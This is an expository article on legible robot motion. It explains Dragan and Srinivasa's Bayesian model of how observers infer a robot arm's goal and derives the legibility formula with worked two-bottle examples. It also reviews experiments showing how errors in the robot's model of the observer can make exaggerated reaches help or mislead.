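# Legible robot motion and the robot's model of how people infer its goal

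## What people infer from a robot's movement, and what the robot assumes about them

Robot motion is legible when a person watching it can quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal. Roboticists study legibility because robots have begun to share tables, kitchens and corridors with people, who guess what a robot will do and adjust their own movements accordingly. A robot can make its goal easier to guess by choosing movements that reveal it early. To choose these movements, the robot needs a model of how people infer goals from movement, and that model can be wrong.

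Suppose two bottles stand close together on a table, and a robot whose hand rests at the near edge has to grasp the one on the right. The shortest reach is nearly a straight line. For much of that reach, the hand is also moving roughly toward the left bottle, so a person across the table cannot yet tell which bottle it will take. If the hand instead swings out to the right and then curves back in, the person can tell much sooner, but the path is longer and few people would expect the hand to take it.

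In this scene, the robot is the actor and the person watching it is the observer. The bottles are the candidate goals, the set from which the observer is assumed to be choosing.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, base their account of robot motion on two kinds of inference an observer can make. In an action-to-goal inference, the person sees part of a reach and works out its goal. For example, if the robot's hand is drifting right, the person infers that it will take the bottle on the right. In a goal-to-action inference, the person already knows which bottle the robot will take and works out how the hand will get there. Both terms come from psychology. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, illustrate them with a friend in the kitchen. Someone who recognises that the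 friend is making coffee expects a cup of coffee to appear, and someone who knows that coffee is the aim expects the friend to fetch water, heat it and put coffee into some container.

Each inference defines a property of motion. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. The inference must be quick because any reach that ends on the right bottle eventually reveals its goal. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects.

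Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference between legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People write carefully when someone else has to read the note, but fall back on habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the habitual scrawl, so the handwriting is predictable even though it is hard to read.

With the bottles, the straight reach is predictable and the swing to the right is legible. The robot cannot have both because of how the observer infers its goal. The posterior is the probability the observer gives a goal after seeing part of the motion. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a movement can raise the posterior of the true goal either by being more likely for a robot with that goal or by being less likely for a robot with any other. The straight reach is already the most likely movement for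 a hand bound for the right bottle, so the robot can raise the posterior further only with a movement that is less likely for a hand bound for the left one. Swinging out is slightly odd as a way to the right bottle and very odd as a way to the left, and this difference shifts the observer's belief toward the right bottle. Such a departure from the efficient path is called an exaggeration.

How much legibility and predictability conflict depends on the scene. Without the left bottle, the straight reach has only one explanation, so it is both legible and predictable. If the bottles are closer together, the robot has to exaggerate its reach more. In another case, from Dragan and Srinivasa, three bottles stand in a row and the robot has to take the middle one. Bending the reach to either side would suggest a neighbouring bottle, so the straight reach is the most legible.

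Robotics researchers did not always separate legibility from predictability. In *Towards Legible Robot Navigation*, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch reviewed 18 articles from 2005 to 2013 and used "legible" for behaviour that both reveals the robot's intentions and meets people's expectations. Their main advice was that the robot should drive as straight towards the goal as possible. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that the two properties are different and often contradict each other. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch knew of that result and suspected that an arm reaching undisturbed differs from a robot whose path a person may cross, but they left the question open.

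The 2013 distinction is still in use. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) uses the same definition of legibility for robots that meet pedestrians in a hallway, and *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) builds on the distinction in robots that learn their movements from data. A robot produces predictable motion if nobody considers the observer. As *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes, typical planning algorithms look for short and efficient trajectories, which people expect when they know the goal.

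### The assumption of efficiency

All this assumes that people infer a goal from a path by judging how well the path serves that goal, which is not obvious. Csibra and Gergely stress that an action doesn't point to a unique goal, nor a goal to a unique action. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. A friend who wants coffee could in principle begin by planting a coffee bush. People settle such questions instantly, so they must be making further assumptions.

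Legible motion rests on the principle of rational action, the assumption that actions serve to bring about goals and that an actor uses the most efficient means the situation allows. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) sets out this principle and proposes that one-year-olds already use it to interpret actions, before they can reason about what others believe or want.

*What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely's keynote address to roboticists, describes the best-known experiment behind the claim. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangular obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the infants either the familiar jump, now over empty space, or a new, straight approach. The infants looked longer at the jump, which is the usual sign that something has violated an expectation.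 In a control version, the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump never had a purpose, and the infants looked equally long at both endings. The first group was apparently surprised that the jump was now unnecessary, since it was the more familiar movement.

Csibra and Gergely discuss two other ways people might attribute goals. An observer can remember what similar actions led to before, or imagine making the movement and ask what goal they would have. A person who meets a robot for the first time has little to remember, and imagination works badly when the robot's body differs from their own. Reasoning about efficiency has neither limitation, so it is the natural choice for a model of people watching robots. But Csibra and Gergely think people probably use all three methods for familiar actions. Someone who has seen a robot fetch the left bottle every morning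 for a month may expect it to do so again, whatever path its hand takes.

There is some evidence that the principle carries over to robots. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, a review, covers studies that found infants can identify a humanoid robot's goals from six and a half months. The review also reports that twelve-month-olds respond to a robot's gaze but do not anticipate an object where it is looking, whereas with a human they do. Designers therefore cannot assume that every cue that works between people will work for a robot.

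People also judge efficiency by more than path length. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed infants of 12 to 15 months an animated agent that jumped over trenches of different depths. The jumps were physically identical and never failed, yet the infants expected the agent to choose the shallower, less dangerous trench, and they inferred which goal it preferred from how much danger it risked. A robot that models its observer therefore needs an assumption about which quantity the observer expects it to keep low, called the expected cost. Path length is a simple choice, but a person may just as well expect the robot's hand to avoid knocking things over.

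### Inverse planning

A robot can use a principle of efficiency to predict roughly what people will think, but it needs numbers to choose between two paths. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) provides a way to calculate them. Planning finds efficient actions for reaching a goal, and inverse planning works backwards from the actions to the goal. For each candidate goal, the observer estimates how likely an approximately efficient actor would have been to move this way. The observer then combines that estimate with how likely the goal was beforehand, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The result is a probability for every goal. Because an approximately efficient actor sometimes takes a poor step, one detour does not rule a goal out.

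Baker and colleagues tested this on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. They judged the dot's movement against the alternatives it had passed up. In one comparison, the dot went round a wall on a path that could lead to goal A or goal B. When the wall was solid, people rated the two goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, they rated B lower for the same path, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

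Across 99 such clips, the best version of the model, which let the dot change its goal on the way, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version that held the goal fixed reached only 0.82 because it had to treat every turn as noise. A crude rule that used only the latest step reached 0.96 because most clips did not distinguish it from full inverse planning. It failed when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not, because people still used the earlier path in those cases.

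The fixed-goal version's weak result matters for the bottle example because Dragan and Srinivasa's observer also assumes that the goal never changes. A hand that swings out to the right and then curves back moves leftwards for a while, and an observer who allows for changes of mind could take that as a switch to the left bottle.

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues showed people the longer paths and asked what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal version fell to 0.57, while the version with changing goals stayed at 0.95. Judging by the best-fitting models, people also now took the dots to be more erratic. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may have been because the task was harder, or because the instructions now mentioned that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go" (the dots were supposed to be aliens). If the instructions were responsible,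 a single remark about the actor changed how much people concluded from its path.

These correlations are impressive, but the experiments gave participants much of the information that a robot would have to guess its observer has. The goals were labeled with letters, participants saw the whole maze from above, and a line on the screen showed the path so far. The results support inverse planning as an account of how people use this information, but they do not show that a person watching a robot in a kitchen has it.

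### A wrong model of the observer

Researchers in artificial intelligence worked on plan recognition long before legible motion. In plan recognition, a program observes an agent and tries to work out its goal, and it fails if its model of the agent is wrong. Baker and colleagues note that many such programs needed to know in advance how likely each action was under each goal, or had to estimate this from a large record of behaviour. Csibra and Gergely warn that human observers, too, may attribute the wrong goal to an agent if they know too little about its constraints.

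With legible motion the mismatch is reversed. The robot is the actor and knows its own goal, but it has to model how the person is modelling it. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, observes that people and robots need to make inferences about each other, and that the robot's actions influence whether people's inferences are correct. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, likewise hold that an agent working with people needs an approximation of their model of the agent, which is a case of what psychologists call second-order theory of mind.

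The observer model is the actor's model of how the observer infers goals from behaviour. An observer-model error is any difference between that model and how the observer actually infers goals. An observer can be mistaken about the robot without the model being in error. For example, if a person wrongly believes that the robot's arm cannot bend at the elbow, and the robot's model includes that belief, the robot can still choose a reach that the person will read correctly. The person may misread the reach if the robot assumes that they understand the arm better than they do.

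It is also hard for the robot to notice that its model of the observer is wrong. A plan-recognition program gets new evidence with every step the agent takes, so it can drop a goal that no longer fits. The robot can correct its model of the observer only if the person reacts in a way it can detect. It may calculate that, halfway through the reach, the person gives the right bottle a probability of 0.9, but that is the modeled observer's probability, and the real person's may be different.

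The error can be in any of several parts of the model, including the set of candidate goals and their prior probabilities, meaning how likely the observer thinks each goal is before the hand moves. If there is a glass to the right of the two bottles and the robot's list omits it, the swing that was supposed to rule out the left bottle looks like a reach for the glass. Yammanuru and colleagues describe planners that deliberately head for a decoy first to mislead a hostile observer; an incomplete list can produce a similar path by accident. The observer may also decide that the hand is going for nothing on the table. Schachner and Carey (2013) note that inefficient movement counts as evidence against a goal, and that people everywhere also watch dance and ritual. An exaggerated reach is inefficient for both bottles, if less so for the right one. The priors can also be wrong. If a person has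 just asked for the left bottle but the robot's model treats the two as equally likely, that person will need more persuading than the robot expects that the hand is going for the right one.

The robot may also be wrong about the cost that people expect its motion to minimize. If it assumes they expect the shortest path, it will misjudge someone who expects the hand to keep well clear of the other bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa say that a key challenge for their method is finding the cost each observer expects.

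The robot also makes assumptions about what the observer sees and knows. A jug may hide the hand during the first part of the reach, when the exaggerated motion would indicate the goal, or the person may be looking at a phone. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that planners generally score legibility over the entire trajectory, which assumes that the observer sees all of it. Even an observer who does may not know that one of the bottles is empty and that the robot has no reason to fetch it.

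Even if an observer considers the same possible goals as the robot's model, and has the cost function and view it assumes, they may update their beliefs differently. For example, the maze experiments show that people can take an actor to be more or less erratic, and can allow for it changing its goal. The same bend in a path can therefore convince one person of the goal immediately, while another needs to see more of the movement.

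The robot's last assumption is about whether the observer takes its movement as a message. A literal reader treats behaviour as the plain pursuit of a goal, while a communicative reader assumes that the actor chose it to inform. Inverse planning describes a literal reader, who supposes that the hand is simply trying to reach a bottle. But a robot that exaggerates its movement is also trying to show its goal, and a person who realises this may start to read the bend in its path as a signal, using rules that the robot's model does not contain.

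## How a robot computes legible motion

To choose between the straight reach and the swing to the right, a robot needs a score for how clearly each one reveals the right bottle as its goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa provided one in 2013, using a formula for the probability that an observer assigns to each possible goal after watching part of a movement. Later that year, Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* added a procedure that searches for movements with a high score. Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, gives the full derivation.

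Roboticists still use the formula. Yammanuru and colleagues based their planner for several observers on it, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses it to describe robot motion that people had interrupted and corrected. Each step of the derivation adds an assumption about the observer, and the formula works only as well as those assumptions hold.

### The path the observer expects

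The model starts with the expected cost, C, a function that gives each path a positive number, which is lower for paths the observer would consider more efficient. If C is path length, the observer expects a straight reach. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use another cost, which adds up the squared speed of the hand over the movement. The lowest-cost movement is then a straight reach at constant speed, and the later calculations become easy. In principle, C covers everything the observer expects of the robot, including how its arm, body and gaze move, but the examples here need only the path of the hand. Choosing any C assumes that the robot knows what the observer expects it to minimise.

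As in inverse planning, the modeled observer allows for some inefficiency. Costlier paths can happen, but they are less probable:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. Each additional unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7, so a path with a cost three units higher than the best path's is about one-twentieth as probable. The expression exp(−C) also serves as a score for predictability.

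Dragan derives this form from the principle of maximum entropy. If the robot knows only the average cost that the observer expects, many probability distributions over paths fit that average. The principle is to choose the one that requires the fewest further assumptions, which makes each path's probability proportional to exp(−λC). The number λ sets how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. The observer is almost certain that the robot will take the lowest-cost path when λ is very large, and considers all paths about equally likely when λ is close to zero.

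Dragan then absorbs λ into C. The formulas still contain the assumption, because the units in which the robot measures cost now determine how erratic the observer takes the robot to be. The maze experiments suggest that people's view of this can shift with the task or the instructions.

### From part of a path to a probability for each goal

Let S be the point where the hand started, Q the point it has reached, and G one of the candidate goals. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

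P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

The last factor is the prior. Dragan gives every goal the same prior, though she notes that the task and the robot's previous actions could provide better priors. The list of goals matters just as much, because the model scales the posteriors to add up to 1 over the listed goals. The modeled observer therefore always believes the hand is going to one of them.

The other factor is the probability that a robot heading for G would have moved as it has so far. To find it, the model weights every path from S to G by exp(−C) and calculates what share of the total weight belongs to paths that begin with the observed movement. If a reach begins like many of the good paths to the right bottle but few of the good paths to the left one, this factor is higher for the right bottle.

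This calculation treats the probability of a path as the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the hand's route to Q doesn't affect the model's prediction of how it will continue. A person who has watched the hand bend to the right may expect it to keep bending, but the model doesn't account for that expectation.

There are infinitely many paths, so the share is a ratio of two integrals, one over all paths from Q to G and one over all those from S to G. A computer can evaluate them exactly for a robot that moves in few dimensions, but this takes too long for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the integrals with Laplace's method, which relies on exp(−C) falling off quickly away from the path with the lowest C, so that most of the integral comes from paths close to it.

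Near the lowest-cost path, C is roughly the cost of that path plus a slope term and a curvature term. The slope term is zero because that path minimizes C, so exp(−C) is approximately a bell curve. Its integral is exp(−cost of the lowest-cost path) times a factor that depends only on the curvature. If C is quadratic, the curvature is the same for every goal, so this factor cancels when the model compares goals, and the model needs only the cost of one path in place of each integral.

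Let V(Q→G) be the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The posterior becomes:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G))

The numerator contains the cost of the movement so far plus the lowest cost of finishing it. The denominator contains the lowest cost of the whole trip. A goal becomes less probable the more it costs to go there through Q than to go there directly.

The modeled observer therefore assumes that the robot will take the most efficient route from now on, whatever it has done before. A legible robot often takes a less efficient one. When its hand is halfway through a swing to the right, for example, the observer expects it to go straight to a bottle, and expects the same again a moment later, when the hand has swung out further.

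Laplace's method is exact for squared speed because that cost is quadratic. Path length is the easiest cost to picture, but it is not quadratic, so the formula is only an approximation for it. Wang and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) both use path length anyway.

The formula can be shortened because the cost of the movement so far, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal and cancels when the posteriors are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves V(S→G) − V(Q→G) for each goal, which is how much the cost of reaching it has fallen since the start. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina proved a similar result for programs that infer where an agent is heading. They showed that cost-based goal probabilities can be computed from the agent's starting point and current location, without the rest of its past behaviour. If one hand goes directly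 to a point above the table and another gets there after circling a jug, the modeled observer draws the same conclusion from both.

### Two bottles on a grid

In this example, the robot's hand is at (0, 0), the right bottle, B, is at (1, 4), and the left bottle, A, is at (−1, 4). One unit is ten centimetres, so the bottles are 20 centimetres apart and about 41 centimetres from the hand. The robot is reaching for B, the cost is path length, and the observer initially thinks the two bottles are equally likely to be the goal.

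Both bottles are 4.12 units from the start, so the starting costs cancel as well. The posterior for B then depends only on how much nearer the hand is to B than to A:

P(B | S→Q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(Q→A) − V(Q→B))))

Halfway along the straight reach, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 units from B and 2.50 from A. This difference of 0.44 gives a posterior for B of about 0.61, up from 0.5 at the start, so the observer has learned little from the first half of the movement.

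If the hand instead swings out through (1.5, 2), it is still 2.06 units from B, because it is now as far to the right of B as it was to the left before, but it is 3.20 units from A. The posterior rises to about 0.76, entirely because the hand is farther from A, the wrong bottle. The whole reach grows from 4.12 to 4.56 units, about 11%.

In the example, the hand is still only two units from A when it touches B, so the model gives B a posterior of 0.88. A real person who saw a hand on a bottle would surely be more confident. Doubling λ, which is equivalent to doubling every length, would raise the posterior to 0.98 at the bottle and 0.71 halfway along the straight reach. The derivation doesn't determine the right value of λ, so the robot's designer has to choose one or fit it to people's judgments.

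### Scoring a path and improving it

Legibility requires the observer to be right early as well as confident, so a posterior at one point isn't enough. The legibility score is a weighted average of the true goal's posterior over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The usual weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the posterior counts fully at the start, half as much at the midpoint and not at all at the end. If the hand passes the waypoint halfway through each movement and moves at a steady speed in each half, the straight reach scores about 0.58 and the swing about 0.65.

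The score assumes that the observer sees the whole movement, and its weight f reflects a decision about when they need to know the robot's goal. A steeper f makes the robot exaggerate its motion earlier. Dragan notes that in the extreme case, the robot signals its goal at the very beginning.

On a real arm, the differences in score can be modest. Dragan and Srinivasa designed two reaches for HERB, a mobile robot with two arms. By their formulas, the direct reach scored 0.63 for legibility and 0.54 for predictability, and the exaggerated reach scored 0.67 for legibility and 0.42 for predictability.

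A robot can also use the score to find a path by gradient ascent, a method that improves something by many small steps in the direction of steepest increase. The robot stores its path as a list of waypoints and begins with the predictable path, the cheapest one under C. It then calculates, for each waypoint, which small shift would raise the score fastest, moves the waypoints accordingly, and repeats the calculation on the new path. For two goals, the shift at time t is proportional to

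f(t) × P(A) × P(B) × (V′(Q→A) − V′(Q→B))

where P(A) and P(B) are the current posteriors and V′ is the gradient of V, which points in the direction in which the remaining cost grows fastest. Each waypoint thus moves so as to make the true goal cheaper to reach and the rival more expensive. With several rivals, the pushes away from them add up, and each counts in proportion to its current posterior, so the path bends most to rule out the likeliest mistake.

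Dragan and Srinivasa limit the size of each step and spread every local change along the rest of the path, keeping the start and goal fixed. Otherwise, neighbouring waypoints could drift apart and make the path jagged.

At the midpoint of the straight reach on the grid, the push to the right is about five times as strong as the push forward. The path begins to bulge to the right, and after more steps it becomes the swing from the bottle scene. This exaggeration results from the calculation and was not programmed in by Dragan and Srinivasa. Animators have long counted exaggeration among their twelve principles, and other roboticists had already programmed animation principles such as anticipation into robot motion.

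The modeled observer believes that the robot is trying to keep C low and sometimes makes mistakes, but the robot is actually trying to raise the legibility score.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a path that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. The result can therefore depend on the initial path, and the predictable path is not always a good starting point. Yammanuru and colleagues replaced gradient ascent with a method that tries random variations of the path, which is less likely to stop at such a path and does not need a gradient. Other recent systems learn to generate legible motion, including the diffusion model in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) summarises this development.

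### What the scene does to the path

Moving the bottles closer together makes the straight reach less informative. If they are one unit apart on the grid instead of two, the posterior halfway along the reach falls from 0.61 to 0.53, so the robot has to exaggerate its motion more.

Scale has a similar effect. Halving every distance on the grid lowers the posterior at the midpoint to 0.55. Dragan explains that over a short distance the robot could still turn to the other goal at little extra cost, so its movement so far is weaker evidence of its goal. This happens because the model measures cost in absolute units. An observer who judged a detour in proportion to the length of the reach would find both sizes of the scene equally clear.

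If a third bottle stands at (0, 4), between the other two, and the robot is reaching for it, the formula gives the middle bottle a posterior of 0.36 halfway along the straight reach and each of the others 0.32. If the hand bends to (0.5, 2) instead, the middle bottle's posterior drops to 0.35 and the right one's rises to 0.40. The straight reach is therefore both the predictable path and the legible one.

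In this case, though, the observer learns very little from even the most legible path, since a blind guess among three bottles would be right a third of the time. Dragan concludes that legible motion has little advantage over predictable motion as scenes become more complex. She suggests that a robot with several things to fetch could use the score to choose an order that makes its goals clearer. With three bottles to clear, for example, it could take an outer one first, so that the middle bottle no longer has another on each side.

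A person expects the robot's hand to keep clear of a wall, so the expected cost C needs a penalty for getting close to it, which keeps the predictable path well away from the wall. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the legible path moves much closer to the wall than the observer would expect if that helps to distinguish the goals. The formula allows this because the penalty for having come near the wall is part of the cost so far, which cancels out. Raising legibility therefore doesn't by itself prevent collisions, so Dragan adds a separate obstacle term to what the robot optimises.

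Obstacles also make V hard to compute, because the lowest-cost remaining path is no longer a straight line and the robot needs the cost of that path for every goal. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a crude estimate of V may be good enough if its errors have little effect on legibility.

### Ever wider detours

Nothing in the score limits how far the robot exaggerates. On the two-bottle grid, if the hand swings out to (4, 2), it moves 40 centimetres to the side to reach a bottle that is only ten centimetres over, and the posterior for B rises again, to about 0.86.

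| Halfway point | Distance to B | Distance to A | Posterior for B | Length of whole reach | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight reach | 2.06 | 2.50 | 0.61 | 4.12 | 0.58 |
| (1.5, 2) | 2.06 | 3.20 | 0.76 | 4.56 | 0.65 |
| (4, 2) | 3.61 | 5.39 | 0.86 | 8.08 | 0.74 |

The wide swing is nearly twice as long as the straight reach, and halfway through it the hand is almost as far from B as when it started. Under the model, a path through (4, 2) is about 50 times less probable than a straight reach for a robot whose goal is B, and about 310 times less probable for a robot whose goal is A. But the posterior depends only on the ratio of these numbers, which is about six to one in favour of B. It doesn't reflect how improbable the movement is for either bottle, because the modeled observer considers no third explanation.

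With path length as the cost, widening the swing always raises the posterior, but by less and less. The hand can never be more than two units nearer to B than to A, so the posterior cannot exceed 0.88. Other costs can remove this limit. *Fast Anticipatory Motion Planning for Close-Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) uses the square of path length, so V becomes the squared distance to the goal. On the grid, the difference between the two remaining costs is then four times the hand's sideways position, and the posterior approaches 1 as the hand moves further out.

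Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals and squared speed as the cost, optimizing legibility without a limit makes the path arbitrarily unpredictable. The gradient pushes every waypoint in the direction from the rival goal to the true one, and it vanishes only at infinity. They therefore capped the path's expected cost, a limit called a trust region.

The model may be unreliable well before the detours become absurd. Masters and Sardina report in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that leading programs that infer goals from cost already give counter-intuitive results when an agent is only slightly inefficient. A legible robot is deliberately inefficient, and each step of gradient ascent that widens the swing makes it more so. On the grid, a wider swing puts the hand further to the right at every moment of the reach, so it always scores higher. A hand that swung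 out a metre would travel nearly two metres to fetch a bottle 41 centimetres away, and the model would rate that reach above every narrower one.

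## When people expect a different motion, or suspect no listed goal

A swing to the right suggests the bottle on the right only if the observer would not expect the same swing from a hand reaching for the one on the left. The formula derives these expectations from the expected cost C, which has been path length or squared speed in the examples so far. Dragan and Srinivasa tested in an experiment whether such a cost comes close enough to what people expect.

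### Two paths and three characters

The experiment used videos of three characters reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a dot on a screen (the "point robot"), the two-armed robot HERB, and a human. Each character reached once along a nearly straight path, which scored higher for predictability, and once along a path that swung out to the right, which scored higher for legibility. Dragan and Srinivasa kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both videos, and cropped out the human's head so that viewers could not follow the eyes.

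They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped anyone who failed a check question, such as what colour the dot had been. Some recruits judged predictability. They saw a character at rest, learned which object it would take, and drew the path they expected, then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined. The other recruits tested legibility. Each watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for.

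In the legibility test, a wrong guess scored zero and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while people who stopped the video at random and guessed would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the paths was statistically significant, so the formula ranked them correctly. But the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest came from differences between people who had watched the same video.

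Scoring a wrong guess as zero treats people as if they would stay wrong for the rest of the reach, though everyone knows the answer once the hand arrives. So Dragan and Srinivasa also estimated the chance of a correct guess at every moment, assuming that each person started at one half and was certain by the end. On this measure, the legible path was ahead throughout, by a large margin for the dot and HERB but a smaller one for the human. People who saw the human swing wide usually guessed correctly, but they took longer to commit to an answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

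### Five ideas of how HERB would reach

The predictability test went less well. Across the three characters, people rated the straight path 0.8 points closer to what they had imagined, again a small effect. The difference was clear for the dot. For the human character, people also drew a straight line, but Dragan and Srinivasa report a p-value of 0.28 for the ratings, which would not support a difference and may be a misprint.

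For HERB, the model scored the straight reach as clearly more predictable than the swing, but people found the swing at least as close to what they expected. Some of their drawings showed a straight line, and others showed something close to the legible path.

To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object. All five expected a different motion or gave a different reason for it:

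- One thought the hand would come from the right because it was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object.
- Another also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach straight for the object and would move one joint at a time, so that its hand would follow two straight lines that met at a point on the right.
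- A fourth expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above, which seemed to suit its hand better.
- The fifth thought it would push against the other object and use it as a prop.

These people may all have expected HERB to be efficient. They disagreed about what its arm could do easily and what it ought to avoid, and a cost based on path length or squared speed accounts for neither. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each person watching it. Some of the disagreement probably arose because they had never seen the arm move, since Dragan reports that about 70% of 16 people chose the straight path as the more expected one after watching HERB make a different reach.

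The swing still made HERB's goal clearer, even though C was wrong about what people expected. This is possible because predictability depends on the cost C gives a path for the robot's actual goal, while legibility depends on the posterior, and so on the difference in that cost between goals. An error that is the same for both goals cancels out of the posterior.

Some errors may even have helped. The two people who expected HERB to keep clear of the other object would have found it natural for the hand to swing right when reaching for the object on the right. If they expected the same care in a reach for the left object, they would have found that swing very strange there. In this scene, avoiding the other object and revealing the goal require much the same movement. When there is a wall on the right, avoiding obstacles and revealing the goal require different movements, because the formula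 sends the hand closer to the wall.

### The same swing with other expectations

The two-bottle grid shows how much such differences can matter. When the hand has swung out to (1.5, 2), the modeled observer compares how wasteful the detour is for each bottle. Going through this point makes the trip to the right bottle, B, 0.44 units longer than the direct route, and the trip to the left bottle, A, 1.58 units longer. These excesses give the same posterior for B as before:

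P(B) = exp(−0.44) / (exp(−0.44) + exp(−1.58)) ≈ 0.76

An observer who expects something other than the shortest path will assign different excesses to the same movement.

| What the observer expects | Excess for B | Excess for A | Posterior for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortest path | 0.44 | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| A hand that keeps well clear of the other bottle | 0 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| An arm that has to swing out to the right before any reach | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
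| An arm that swings right in order to reach left | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The second observer learns more from the swing than the robot calculates. The third learns nothing from it, because the detour is equally wasteful for both bottles. The person who thought HERB would move one joint at a time might be like the third observer, if she expected the arm to start the same way whichever object it was reaching for.

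The fourth observer draws the wrong conclusion. Drivers of long lorries sometimes steer right before they turn left, and someone could easily believe that a large robot arm needs to do something similar. That person would take a swing to the right as the start of a reach for the left bottle. The observer started at 0.50, so the swing is slightly worse than no information.

In all four cases, the robot calculates 0.76. It would also calculate that a wider swing is better, but a wider swing would not help the third observer and could mislead the fourth even more. The detour helps when the observer thinks it is more wasteful for the wrong goal than for the right one. The robot can misjudge how wasteful the detour seems for each goal and still communicate its own, as long as it is right about which seems more wasteful.

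### A swing that made guesses worse

An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows that exaggeration can backfire. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) first observed how people show each other what they are reaching for. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles five centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter across the table was busy with a laptop. In the other, he watched, and the participants had to make their choice as clear as possible by movement alone.

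When people were trying to communicate, they moved a little more slowly, taking 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650. They also opened their hand fully earlier in the reach, and many grasped the bottle differently. But they rarely swung out to the side, and those who did were mostly reaching past the other bottle.

Kebüde and colleagues then made videos of the robot arm using every combination of these cues. Thirty people watched 96 videos each, stopping each one as soon as they were sure of the target. The score was the fraction of the video that had played for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong guess, so lower scores were better.

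| Cues in the robot's reach | Mean score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggeration | 0.629 |
| Changed grasp | 0.515 |
| Exaggeration and changed grasp | 0.493 |
| All four: slower reach, earlier hand opening, exaggeration, changed grasp | 0.444 |

Exaggeration on its own made people slower or less accurate. All four combinations with exaggeration but no changed grasp scored worse than the plain reach, and all four with both scored better.

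This experiment did not directly test the legibility formula, because Kebüde and colleagues took the shape of the swing from one participant's reaches and did not optimise it for the observer. They suggest the swing may have failed because people watched from a single viewpoint on a flat screen, where depth is hard to judge.

The effect of the grasp suggests another explanation, which they did not test. Swinging out is an efficient way to take the bottle from the side, but it is wasteful if the hand then takes it from the front. With a changed grasp, people could therefore have recognised a purpose in the swing. Dragan and Srinivasa had proposed something similar for future robots, which could grasp an object from the side to be legible and from closer to the front to be predictable.

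### When neither bottle explains the movement

The observers so far have different expectations, but they all assume the robot's goal is one of the two bottles. A person who sees a strange enough movement may decide that its goal is neither. Dragan and Srinivasa recognised this possibility when they found that their score kept rising as detours got wider. They suggest that people may stop comparing the listed goals and believe instead that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else.

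*Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* cites evidence that when another person's movement is inefficient for any external goal, adults assume that the movement itself is the goal. A hand that swings far out to the right might then look like a wave or a stretch.

The formula does not let an observer conclude that the robot has none of the listed goals. The simplest repair is to add another hypothesis to the list. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) does this in a general model of how people interpret an agent's behaviour. The modelled observer accepts that all their ideas about the agent may be wrong and that its behaviour may come from an "unknown model". Behaviour that fits none of the known explanations makes the unknown model more probable.

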